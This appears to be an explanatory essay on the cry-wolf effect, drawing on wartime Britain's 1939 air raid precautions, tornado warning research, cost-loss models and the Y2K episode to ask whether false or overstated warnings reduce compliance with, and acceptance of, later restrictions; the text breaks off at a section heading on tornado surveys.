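# How overstated or postponed danger warnings affect public acceptance of later restrictions

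## What is a failed warning, and what could it change?

Governments sometimes restrict what people may do because they expect a disaster that then comes late, comes in a milder form, or does not come. This happened in Britain in 1939. *August 1939*, a chapter of Titmuss's (1950) official history of wartime social policy, recounts that the government believed war with Germany would open with an immediate air attack on civilians. On 1 September, two days before Britain declared war, the authorities began moving mothers and children out of the cities, sent tens of thousands of hospital patients home and blacked out the country at sunset. The mass attacks on London began a year later. *The Phase of Uncertainty*, a later chapter, reports that by the end of 1939 more than 900,000 of the evacuated mothers and children had gone home, some newspapers were attacking the air raid precautions as a waste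 of money, and people were grumbling about the blackout.

The usual view is that the absence of the bombers made people less willing to accept the restrictions, and would have made them less willing to accept the next ones. In the cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. If the effect is strong, anyone who warns early, on uncertain evidence, will get less attention later. That possibility matters to weather services, health ministries and water companies, and to the researchers and companies that now warn about artificial intelligence.

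### Five things that people call crying wolf

People use the phrase for at least five different situations, and the warner is at fault in only some of them.

A false alarm is a warning after which the danger warned of does not occur. Honest forecasting routinely produces false alarms. If a US forecaster issues tornado warnings for storms that each have a 30 per cent chance of forming a tornado, about seven in ten of those warnings will be false alarms. A single false alarm is therefore very weak evidence against the person who raised it. Brenda Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, compares warnings to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. The forecaster's record is a fairer test. The false alarm ratio, which is the share of all warnings that turn out to be false alarms,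 has to be weighed against the number of missed events, which are dangers that strike without a warning.

An overstated warning gives a danger a higher probability or severity than the evidence available at the time supported. Here the fault lies in the warning itself, and the outcome does not settle whether there was one, since a disaster can follow an overstated warning too. The British casualty forecasts of the 1930s are a candidate. Officials multiplied the expected weight of bombs by fifty casualties a ton, a figure that the Air Staff had taken from sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18; by 1937, according to *The Expected Consequences*, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it came from. Figures for almost the whole bombing of Barcelona in the Spanish civil war, which reached the Home Office around the middle of 1939, worked out at about 17. (Titmuss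 is lenient about this. Ministers had a duty to consider the worst, he argues, and could not have known how the war would go.)

A postponed warning is one whose predicted date passes and is replaced by a later one. Suppose a water company says in March that the reservoirs will be empty by May, and in May that they will be empty by July. The company never says the danger is over, so people never have a clear moment to call the warning false. Britain came close to this in December 1939, when the Air Staff saw no reason to revise its pre-war assumptions and held that heavy attacks might still come at any time. It was right, and the heavy bombing of London began the following September.

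A government may also extend a restriction past its announced end. If it closes schools for three weeks and in the third week adds three more, it may have judged the danger correctly. Its statement about how long the closure would last was wrong, but people who resent the extension may still believe everything it said about the disease.

An averted danger is one that did not occur because people acted on the warning, and it can look like a false alarm afterwards. *Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) tells a version of the fable in which the boy sees a real wolf, but the noise of the villagers running to help drives it off before they see it. After this happens several times, they conclude that there is no wolf and stay at home. Whether or not this is the original tale, as Mackie holds, it describes a real predicament, in which someone whose warnings were accurate gets a reputation for lying. Nobody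 can observe what would have happened if the villagers had ignored the warnings, so a warner who was simply wrong can also claim to have averted a danger.

One episode can belong under several of these headings, as Britain's does, and the public does not sort episodes as a forecaster would. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people in US counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked them what a false alarm is. About 41 per cent described a warning that had good grounds but did not come true. Another 35 per cent described a warning without just cause, anything from a spotter's mistake to a deliberate lie. About 7 per cent thought of a siren test or a faulty system, and 2 per cent said that false alarms do not exist. The sample had too many women, white people and over-65s, and only 11 per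 cent of the phone numbers called led to an interview, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But people who answer survey questions about "false alarms" evidently have different things in mind.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

After a failed warning, fewer people may believe the next one. People may also lose trust in the warner's competence or motives. In the tornado interviews, one respondent remarked that "weathermen aren't perfect", while another said "they lied to us". Better forecasts could win back people who doubt the forecaster's competence, but may not be enough for those who suspect a lie, because they have reason to discount the forecaster's explanation for the failed warning too.

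The other two outcomes are compliance and acceptance. Compliance means following a warning or restriction. Acceptance means thinking a restriction is justified, or supporting it politically, whether or not one complies with it. A restriction is a rule that limits what people or firms may do, as distinct from advice.

Research on warnings gives good reasons to treat these four as separate, rather than as measures of one underlying quantity such as public confidence. A fall in one need not imply a fall in the rest. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) describes response as a sequence in which people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them, decide what to do, and do it. Someone who believes the warning may still stay because they have no car, and someone who doubts it may leave because the neighbours are leaving, which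 the paper counts as a major influence on evacuation. Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, has had eight false siren alarms in four years. They left one resident still afraid of the siren but no longer ready to leave at once. She told Nautilus, a science magazine, that another siren would probably still have given her a rush of panic, but that she would have waited to find out whether it was real.

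Trust may be both a cause and a result of how people perceive false alarms. In the tornado interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters more reported fewer false alarms. False alarms may have eroded trust among the others, but it is just as possible that people who like a forecaster forgive or forget false alarms. Trainor and colleagues accept that the influence probably runs both ways.

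The largest difference is between complying with advice and accepting a compulsory restriction. Sheltering from a tornado takes part of an afternoon, and anyone who doubts the warning can ignore it. A restriction may last for months. It also applies to people who doubt the warning, usually with a penalty for breaking it, and it stays in force only while enough politicians support it. People can obey a rule they think is absurd or quietly break one they support.

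Britain's first winter of war provides evidence about both compliance and acceptance. Evacuation was voluntary, so the number of people who drifted back to the cities shows how many had stopped following the advice. The blackout was compulsory, and the history records complaints about it, which are evidence about acceptance but not about whether people kept their windows dark. The complaints also had a cause unrelated to the absence of bombers, because road deaths nearly doubled in September 1939 and people blamed the lighting restrictions. Some of the pressure came from a narrow group. The president of the British Employers' Confederation objected that full-time civil defence workers were apparently idle while their employers badly needed them. Averaging opinion across the whole public would miss how much a few such objectors can affect whether a rule survives.

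### The causal chain

For a failed warning to make people refuse a later restriction, five things have to happen in turn.

1. The warning fails: the danger does not come, or comes later or milder than the warner said.
2. People notice that it failed.
3. They blame the warner, and not bad luck, or the uncertainty of forecasting, or their own success in preventing the harm.
4. They carry that blame over to the next warning.
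5. They turn their doubt into refusal, by ignoring advice, breaking a rule or opposing it politically.

Any of these steps can fail. People may not notice that a tornado warning was false, because the US National Weather Service does not announce it and they have to work it out from the weather around them. In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), although in most of their counties more than half of the warnings had been false alarms.

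Even people who notice a failed warning may not blame whoever issued it, since many of the same respondents thought a false alarm could be justified. Nor does a false alarm always make people less willing to heed the next warning. In January 2018 a state agency in Hawaii mistakenly sent residents an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. In a follow-up study that Nautilus describes, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be readier to take precautions next time. The effect is even harder to predict when the next warning concerns a different danger and comes from a different body, because people may see no connection or may lump all the experts together.

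The mayor of Carnation drove to the town's evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. This is a clear case of refusal, but people were refusing advice, after a series of equipment faults. To overturn a restriction, the same doubt would also have to influence political decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people at each stage went on to the next. Of those who lived through a failed warning, half would notice the failure, a quarter would blame the warner, an eighth would carry the blame over, and a sixteenth would refuse. The real shares surely vary with the kind of failure, but researchers can find a large effect at one link even when the effect at the end of the chain is small.

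One complication is that false alarms might affect behaviour without going through the second link. Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, although their impression of how often false alarms happened did not track the actual ratio or predict what they did. False alarms may make people less responsive even if nobody keeps count, or those counties may differ in some way that the study did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution about the result.

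Resentment of the burdens can also lead people to doubt the danger. In Titmuss's account of 1939, evacuation had split families and disrupted schools, prices were rising, and people were in a mood to exaggerate their difficulties. He writes that they were "in consequence" prepared to scale down the risk of air attack. On this reading, they came to doubt the danger partly because they were sick of the burdens. A survey which finds that people who doubt a danger also oppose the restrictions cannot, by itself, distinguish this from a cry-wolf effect.

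### Who holds which view

Specialists have mostly argued about advice to shelter or leave, and much less about compulsory restrictions. Many emergency managers and forecasters assume that false alarms make communities complacent. Mackie reports that in 2010 the US National Weather Service said it was trying to reduce false alarms for this reason. Some laboratory evidence supports the assumption. Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus's summary of his 1984 book, each false alarm made the warning system less credible. Research linking high false alarm ratios to more tornado deaths and injuries also supports the assumption.

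Disaster researchers have long replied that this fear is a myth. Mileti and Peek put "False alarms are problems" on a list of myths about warnings, along with the idea that people panic. They recommend treating many false alarms as opportunities, because a false alarm that officials explain can leave people better informed about the hazard. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, concluded from surveys in the southeastern United States that worries about a complacent public "may be overblown". But under their heading, Mileti and Peek claim only that false alarms do not always weaken the response, and they allow that people will eventually ignore sirens that keep going off by accident with no explanation. This is close to a third position, that false alarms weaken the response under some conditions but not others.

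Mackie roughly holds the conditional view. In 2011 she complained that managers and researchers were arguing over warning fatigue without having settled what it was or how to measure it. Her later briefing note separates single false alarms from repeated ones, and explained ones from unexplained ones. She also describes how Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, changed his mind. He at first thought the effect was weak, because people understand that a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a disaster nobody warned them about. Three years later, writing about flu pandemics, he thought it was a huge problem. He may have been right both times, about different hazards. The conditional view is consistent with both judgments, but unless its supporters say beforehand which conditions produce the effect, almost any result will fit it.

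## How many false alarms should a good warner raise?

People who argue about whether false alarms do harm tend not to ask first how many a competent warner would raise anyway. If the danger is serious and precautions impose little burden, most warnings, and sometimes nearly all, should turn out to be false alarms.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting yourself costs C, and that the protection would prevent a loss of L if the danger came. If the danger has probability p, doing nothing costs you p × L on average, while protecting yourself costs C whatever happens. So it is worth acting when

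p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule. Its use in weather forecasting goes back at least to a 1922 paper by the meteorologist Anders Ångström.

Suppose protection costs £1 and prevents a loss of £100. A warning is then justified even when the chance of the loss is only 2 per cent. Someone who heeds a hundred such warnings spends £100 and on average avoids two losses, worth £200. The other 98 warnings are false alarms, but the person is still £100 better off. A warner who waited until the danger was more likely than not would save people many small sums but leave them unprotected against every disaster that had seemed unlikely.

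Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's villagers. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to run up the hill, responding costs them $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a wolf, and as many as nine shouts in ten could be false alarms. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when about two in three alarms were false, which was too soon by this arithmetic, although the calculation leaves out the fact that the boy was lying.

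The rule treats each warning separately, assuming that people will respond to the next one regardless of how the last one turned out. The cry-wolf effect calls that assumption into question.

### What a false alarm does to a reasonable listener

Even a reasonable listener should trust a warner a little less after a false alarm. How much less depends on what the warner claimed. The following example uses invented numbers.

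A listener gives odds of 4 to 1 that a warner is informative rather than worthless. The danger follows an informative warner's warnings as often as the warner claims, and never follows a worthless warner's. The listener's cost-loss ratio is 1 to 100, so they act whenever the danger seems at least 1 per cent likely.

Suppose the warner claims a 2 per cent chance of danger each time. At odds of 4 to 1, the listener is 80 per cent sure that the warner is informative, so they estimate the danger at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 per cent and act. An informative warner has a 98 per cent chance of raising a false alarm and a worthless one is certain to, so by Bayes' rule each false alarm multiplies the odds by 0.98. After n false alarms in a row, the odds are 4 × 0.98ⁿ. The listener stops acting once their estimate falls below 1 per cent, which happens when the odds fall below 1. The odds are 1.013 after 68 false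 alarms and 0.992 after 69, so the listener stops after the 69th.

Now suppose the warner claims a 50 per cent chance of danger each time. The listener has a reason to be more patient, because the danger stays above 1 per cent until the listener is less than 2 per cent sure of the warner, which is odds of 1 to 49. But each false alarm halves the odds. They are 1 to 32 after seven false alarms and 1 to 64 after eight, so the listener stops listening after the eighth.

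The same sums give the chance that a warner will have such a run of false alarms from the start.

| Warner | False alarms before the listener stops | Chance of that many in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 2%, true chance 2% | 69 | 25% |
| Claims 50%, true chance 50% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Claims 50%, true chance 2% | 8 | 85% |

Overstating a danger loses the listener's trust much faster than warning often does. A warner who issues twice as many 2 per cent warnings loses trust about twice as fast, but a single false alarm at 50 per cent does as much damage as 34 at 2 per cent. A forecaster can withstand that damage if the 50 per cent is honest, because half of the warnings come true, but not if they privately believe 2 per cent and say 50 to get people to act. Even a warner who honestly says 2 per cent has a one in four chance of losing the listener's trust through bad luck.

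The illustration is unrealistically harsh in one respect, because the listener considers only two kinds of warner. A more flexible listener would allow for someone who sees real dangers and exaggerates them, and could divide that warner's 50 per cent by 25 and go on acting. The illustration also assumes too much in giving the listener an exact number and expecting them to remember it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers hear a boy announce a 5 per cent chance, find no wolf, and conclude that his probabilities are wrong. If people hear every warning as a prediction that the danger will occur, they will treat the honest 2 per cent warner like the exaggerator.

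### When the warner and the public have different costs

The fable's arithmetic treats the village as one person, but suppose the shepherd owns the sheep and the neighbours have to come running. The ratio of harm from a false alarm to harm from a missed wolf might be 1 to 100 for the shepherd and 1 to 10 for the neighbours, who would lose only a little if a wolf came. At a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, the shepherd should shout and the neighbours should stay at home. Each may think the other unreasonable even though they agree on how likely a wolf is.

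The problem is worse when the chance of a wolf is 90 per cent, because the shepherd has only one shout for every level of danger. If the neighbours know that he shouts at anything above 1 per cent, they can infer only that the chance is above that. If the average chance across his shouts is below the 10 per cent at which they think it worth running, they will sensibly ignore them all, even when the chance is 90 per cent. He would do better to shout less often, or to say how likely the wolf is.

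Some people who worry about AI have argued that the usual attitude to false alarms is itself the problem, because the fear of being accused of crying wolf keeps people silent until a danger is undeniable, when a warning is much less useful. They would rather record each warner's predictions and score them all than denounce anyone whose predicted danger fails to arrive. A common reply is that audiences do overreact to false alarms, so a warner who knows this has a good reason to save their credibility for when it matters most. One answer is to try to change how audiences react. Another is that warners should report what they believe and let listeners decide how much to discount it.

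Scoring is a good idea, but it works slowly for unlikely dangers. In the illustration above, 69 false alarms in a row shifted the listener's odds only from 4-to-1 to about even. Nobody will collect 69 results on a danger that might come once in a lifetime, and a warner who gives no date or probability may never produce a result to score. Even a perfect record would not settle a dispute like the shepherd's, where the two sides agree about the probability but disagree about who should bear the burden.

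### Models of people who stop responding

Whether people respond less after false alarms is an empirical question, and the answer is disputed for weather warnings. Several researchers have asked what a warner should do if people do respond less.

Roulston and Smith start from the cost-loss rule and let compliance depend on the threshold, the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, so fewer people comply. In their simplest version, the forecasts are accurate, every probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so if the forecaster warns at 10 per cent, a tenth of people comply. When protection is very cheap, the forecaster should warn at almost any probability under the cost-loss rule alone, but with this compliance included, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about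 58 per cent. On the same assumptions, warning at 58 per cent would prevent 38 per cent of the losses, compared with about 10 per cent if the forecaster warned at 10 per cent.

The UK Met Office then used a threshold of 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high by the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it. Their result matches the Met Office's threshold strikingly well, but they chose the simplest available link between threshold and compliance.

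Roulston and Smith then let the strength of the cry-wolf effect vary, by making compliance equal to the threshold raised to a power λ. At λ = 0 everybody complies whatever the forecaster does, and higher values mean less tolerance of false alarms. Raising the threshold helps most when people are mildly intolerant. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, λ at about 0.2 and confident forecasts fairly common, the best threshold is about 30 per cent, not 1 per cent, and using it cuts total costs by more than half. The gain is under 5 per cent for rare events and a very intolerant public, the case where people worry most about crying wolf, because such a public responds only to near-certain warnings, which a forecaster of rare events can almost never give. Roulston and Smith say that the true relation between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood, and they would prefer forecasters to publish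 probabilities and leave the decision to the user. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) summarises earlier research showing that people given probabilities tend to decide better, though not as well as they could.

In that model people respond mechanically, whereas *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) treats the public as a player with its own interests. An authority receives a signal, such as a smoke detector reading, which is right with some known probability, and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees the order but not the signal, knows how accurate the signals are, and decides whether to leave.

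Problems arise when the authority and the evacuee weigh false alarms against missed dangers differently, as the shepherd and his neighbours do. Suppose the authority wants people to leave even after a reassuring signal, while the evacuee would leave only after a threatening one. The authority is then tempted to order evacuations after some reassuring signals too. The evacuee can't tell which orders these are, and so obeys only some of the time.

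Rigos and colleagues report partial compliance when the signal is 80 per cent accurate and full compliance at 90 per cent, but the figures in their example do not quite produce this result. The chance of a threat is 0.05 per cent, the loss is $1.5 million, and leaving costs the evacuee $200. Each departure costs the authority $100, plus $20 for the order. The expected loss from staying is therefore $750, so anyone would pay $200 to leave even if the order carried no information, and everybody should obey at 80 per cent accuracy. Their equations do produce the reported pattern if leaving costs $1,000. At 80 per cent accuracy, the authority then orders an evacuation after every threatening signal and about 60 per cent of the reassuring ones, and people obey fewer than a quarter of the orders. At 90 per cent, the authority no longer gains by ordering an evacuation after a reassuring signal,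 and everyone obeys.

More than 99% of the orders that everyone obeys are still false alarms, because real threats are so rare. People in this game disobey because they suspect the authority of ordering evacuations on weak grounds. Nobody learns from experience, so past false alarms have no effect, and the game is not strictly a model of the cry-wolf effect as defined here. But it does explain how people could come to distrust an authority that has never lied about its evidence, and why the recommended remedy is better detection rather than fewer warnings. Rigos and colleagues also advise authorities to announce their evacuation drills, since unannounced ones make the next order less credible.

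In *Socio-meteorology*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021) simulate a thousand years of floods and forecasts in an imaginary community whose preparedness depends on past experience. Preparedness is an average of memory and trust in the warning system. Memory jumps when a flood does damage and fades by 2.8 per cent in each year without one. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed event.

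In one run of the model, a cluster of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduces trust. When a severe flood comes in year 452, the forecasters warn of it correctly, but it still does more damage than in a version of the model without trust, because people are less prepared. Since false alarms reduce trust, the forecasters in this model do better by withholding some warnings, even if responding to a warning costs nothing and the cost-loss rule would favour warning at the slightest risk. They can't withhold too many, because missed events also reduce trust. The best threshold for warning is high if a false alarm reduces trust eight times as much as a missed event, and low if the reverse is true.

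The threshold matters most where high levees make floods rare, because memories of the last flood have faded and forecasters get few chances to win back trust by being right. A badly chosen threshold also does more harm when forecasts are poor. As forecasts improve, the best threshold depends more on whether people lose more trust over false alarms or over missed events. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their equation for trust, and that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect exists for weather disasters. Their simulation assumes the effect, so it can't be evidence for it.

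### The Y2K bug and averted danger

All these calculations assume that someone can tell afterwards which warnings were false alarms, which is hard when people act on the warning. The best-known case is the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. During the 1990s experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control and, at the most extreme, of the collapse of civilisation. Governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*, a retrospective, that the sceptics said they had been right all along, while the people who had organised the repairs took credit for preventing the failures.

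Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, argues that the repairs prevented the failures. He led the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he had both a stake in the question and direct knowledge of it. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward. The computers of a Swedish nuclear reactor failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Engineers missed other faults. Software in a British pathology laboratory system miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

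These examples show that the bug was real, but not that leaving it unfixed would have led to disaster. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, and that 4 per cent of those, about three controllers, had a problem with the year 2000. Three faulty controllers can still stop a production line or spoil food, but they would be unlikely to cause a wider collapse. Thomas himself says that the threat was exaggerated to some extent, partly by suppliers with something to sell and partly by people trying to draw attention to a serious problem.

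The economist John Quiggin had called the fears overblown in newspaper columns in 1998 and 1999, so he too had a position to defend. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted. He accepts that some systems needed repair in advance, but thinks organisations should have waited to fix the rest until something broke, as they did with other software faults. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to raise the alarm, expected 35 per cent of the failures to occur during 1999, as financial years and forward-looking calculations ran into 2000, and 55 per cent during 2000 itself. Quiggin's best evidence is that nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, which he thinks should have brought the forecast for 2000 close to zero. But many of the most important systems had been fixed before 1999, so the lack of reported failures that year is weak evidence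 of what unrepaired systems would have done.

Comparisons between countries look like a way out, because some countries did much less than others. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Neither suffered serious failures. But the comparison has several weaknesses:

- Italy did spend money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations sponsored, estimated spending in 1999 per telephone line, as a rough measure of how much technology each country had. According to the figures that Thomas quotes, the United States spent $195, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38.
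- The countries may have had different amounts to fix. A commenter on Quiggin's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) pointed out that the United States had more old mainframes and Italy more small firms. Quiggin's view is that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied more on outdated code.
- Late starters benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of business software from a dollar or two to a few cents. Quiggin replies that if it was possible to piggyback on American repairs, Australia should have done so as well.
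- Some failures may have gone unreported. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's Y2K committee, said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about theirs, as the Deseret News reported in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Small American firms are a cleaner comparison because they were in the same country as the firms that spent heavily. Surveys had found many of them unprepared, yet they came through well. The US government's Y2K council explained afterwards that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. More than 70 per cent of surveyed companies had already had Y2K glitches before 1 January 2000, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin points out that the council's explanation implies that fixing things when they broke had worked.

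The comparisons suggest that raising spending from Italy's level to America's brought few visible benefits. They don't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because the countries that did little were using software that others had fixed. Computerworld, a trade newspaper, reported an estimate by the market research firm International Data Corporation that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, which is less than a quarter of even the lower estimate of the total.

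The warners' predictions for people who ignored them are better evidence of overstatement. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from countries that they thought unprepared. The forecasters believed that nobody had averted the danger in these places, and their forecasts turned out to be wrong. Some people later argued that other countries' repairs had protected the laggards. That may well be partly true, but it would be more convincing if someone had said it in 1999. It therefore seems that repairs averted a real danger in some systems, but that the Y2K warnings overstated the danger to many others.

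In a 2000 survey of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers, 63 per cent thought that Y2K had been mostly hype. The warners themselves suffered little for this. Quiggin notes that managers who skipped the repairs would have risked lawsuits if anything had failed, and that nobody sued those who overspent. But Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on other subjects, such as climate change.

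## Do repeated false alarms make people ignore weather warnings?

Weather warnings are the best place to look for a cry-wolf effect because false alarms are easy to identify. A tornado either touches down in the warned area or it doesn't, and taking shelter does nothing to stop it. With Y2K, by contrast, no one can observe what would have happened without the repairs. Forecasters also issue enough warnings for researchers to compare people with different histories of false alarms. Experiments find a small effect. Outside the laboratory, one well-known study finds a large effect, and others find a modest one or none.

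### Experiments

Much of the later research starts from Breznitz's experiments with cancelled shocks. In those experiments warnings lost credibility, but doubting a warning is not the same as deciding to go unprotected. Breznitz also told his volunteers that the danger had been cancelled, which the weather service does not do when a tornado warning expires. Mackie quotes his claim that past experience "automatically" alters the next episode. The claim doesn't specify the direction of the change, and she asks whether people who have been through a disaster become more attentive to warnings or more complacent.

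LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, measured decisions as well as trust. Psychology students at the University of Washington played the part of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spread salt brine on the roads, which cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. Most of the students also had a computerised aid that advised them whether to salt. The company's money was imaginary, but students who did well won a few real dollars.

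At these prices, the cost-loss rule is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20 per cent. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation on the same experiment, LeClerc (2014) explains that he varied the false alarms by changing the aid's threshold. One version used 20 per cent, and the others used 10, 30 or 40 per cent. Everyone faced the same weather, with 18 freezing nights.

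| Aid advises salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed | Final balance for following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $0 |

Students with the 10 per cent version followed its advice less often, trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions than students with the 20 per cent version. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. But they described false alarms as only "a subtle contributing factor" when people fail to comply.

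The word "subtle" seems right, because the test statistics in LeClerc's dissertation imply that the version of the aid accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in trust and 11 per cent of the variation in compliance. The cry-wolf effect explains only part of the 11 per cent, because students also tended to disregard the 40 per cent version, which raised the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezes. As false alarms became rarer, compliance with the advice rose and then fell, but trust in the forecasts kept rising, so measuring trust alone would have favoured the worst version of the aid.

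The experiment compared only false alarm ratios from 53 to 68 per cent, so we can't infer from it how people would behave at ratios of 20 or 95 per cent. The advice at the 10 per cent threshold was slightly worse than at the 20 per cent threshold, as the final balances show, and students may have been reacting partly to that. Lowering the false alarm ratio a little below 64 per cent made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling students the chance of freezing alongside the advice improved both.

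LeClerc had suspected false alarms because of an earlier version of the task. In that version, students who had only the aid's advice did hardly better than students with a bare forecast, and on average they followed the aid for just three nights. Almost 60 per cent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. The cry-wolf effect was modest, weaker than these results suggested, when LeClerc added a comparison group with fewer false alarms, which the earlier version had lacked.

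People who work with automatic alarms show similar habits. LeClerc's review of this research reports that people respond more slowly to less reliable alarms, and that drivers comply more with warning systems that raise fewer false alarms. Some people respond to about the same share of alarms as turn out to be genuine, a habit called probability matching. About 75 per cent of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so someone who did this with tornado warnings would take shelter for only about one in four. But people tolerate more false alarms when they can tell what caused them.

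*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with a more varied sample of 2,000 UK residents, recruited online in July 2020. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant went through ten imaginary seasons with 500 points, worth £5, at stake. A forecast gave the chance of an extreme season, which would wipe out the points, and included a warning if that chance was 60 per cent or more. Participants then said how much they would pay for full protection. At the end, the computer picked one season to count and drew a price at random. Participants bought protection at that price if they had offered at least that much, so they had no reason to offer less than they thought it was worth.

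A third of the participants received accurate forecasts, a third received forecasts that mostly overstated the danger, and a third received forecasts that mostly understated it. In the overstated group, a season with a 15 per cent chance of being extreme might be forecast at 60 per cent. Over the first nine seasons, about 58 per cent of that group's warnings were false alarms, compared with about a quarter in the accurate group. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared what people offered.

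After a warning, people who had received accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and those who had received overstated ones offered 305. This difference of about 8 per cent is the cry-wolf effect, and it is small by the usual convention (0.2 standard deviations). The chance stated in the forecast mattered more than the history of false alarms, and both groups raised their offers about equally steeply as that chance rose. When the tenth season came without a warning, both groups offered 170 points, so the false alarms hadn't made people suspicious of reassurance.

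The participants may even have reacted too little. In the overstated group, an extreme season followed only about 42 per cent of warnings. Someone who cared only about average winnings and relied only on that record would offer about 210 points after a warning, compared with about 370 in the accurate group. On that basis, the two groups' offers should have differed by roughly 160 points, but they differed by 25. Nine seasons is a short record, and it was reasonable to give some weight to the forecast itself. Still, overstated warnings should do more damage than honest false alarms, and people continued to offer most of what they would have offered otherwise.

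The limited damage from false alarms did not fade. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers for protection in the tenth about as much as those in seasons seven to nine. Similarly, in LeClerc's earlier experiment, students who began with inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. By contrast, the group that had experienced many missed events offered more for protection in the tenth season whether or not there was a warning, and recent misses had a larger effect than old ones.

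In both forecasting experiments, participants saw after every warning whether the danger had come. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice that a warning has failed, so the experiments removed one of the main obstacles to a cry-wolf effect. But the participants were risking a few pounds or dollars in front of a screen, and they couldn't copy their neighbours or check the sky.

### Tornado deaths

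Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in places with a higher false alarm ratio. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

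Simmons and Sutter estimate that the fall in the national false alarm ratio over the period alone reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent. False alarms mattered about as much as how early warnings came. They conclude that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

A comparison like this has to hold constant the other things that affect how many people a tornado kills, such as its strength and the number of people in its path. The regression adjusts only for the factors it includes, so unmeasured differences could still affect the estimates. For example, hills and trees might hide approaching tornadoes in some places. Forecasters there would get fewer reports from spotters and might raise more false alarms, and residents would be less able to see the danger for themselves. More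 of them would die even if everyone took every warning seriously. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues make this objection to observational studies in general, because where people live affects the accuracy of their forecasts and is also correlated with their income, background risk and willingness to take risks.

Casualty figures also don't show what people did when the warning came. Simmons and Sutter inferred from the deaths that fewer people had taken shelter and, as Trainor and colleagues point out, described their evidence about behaviour as indirect.

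### Surveys after tornado warnings

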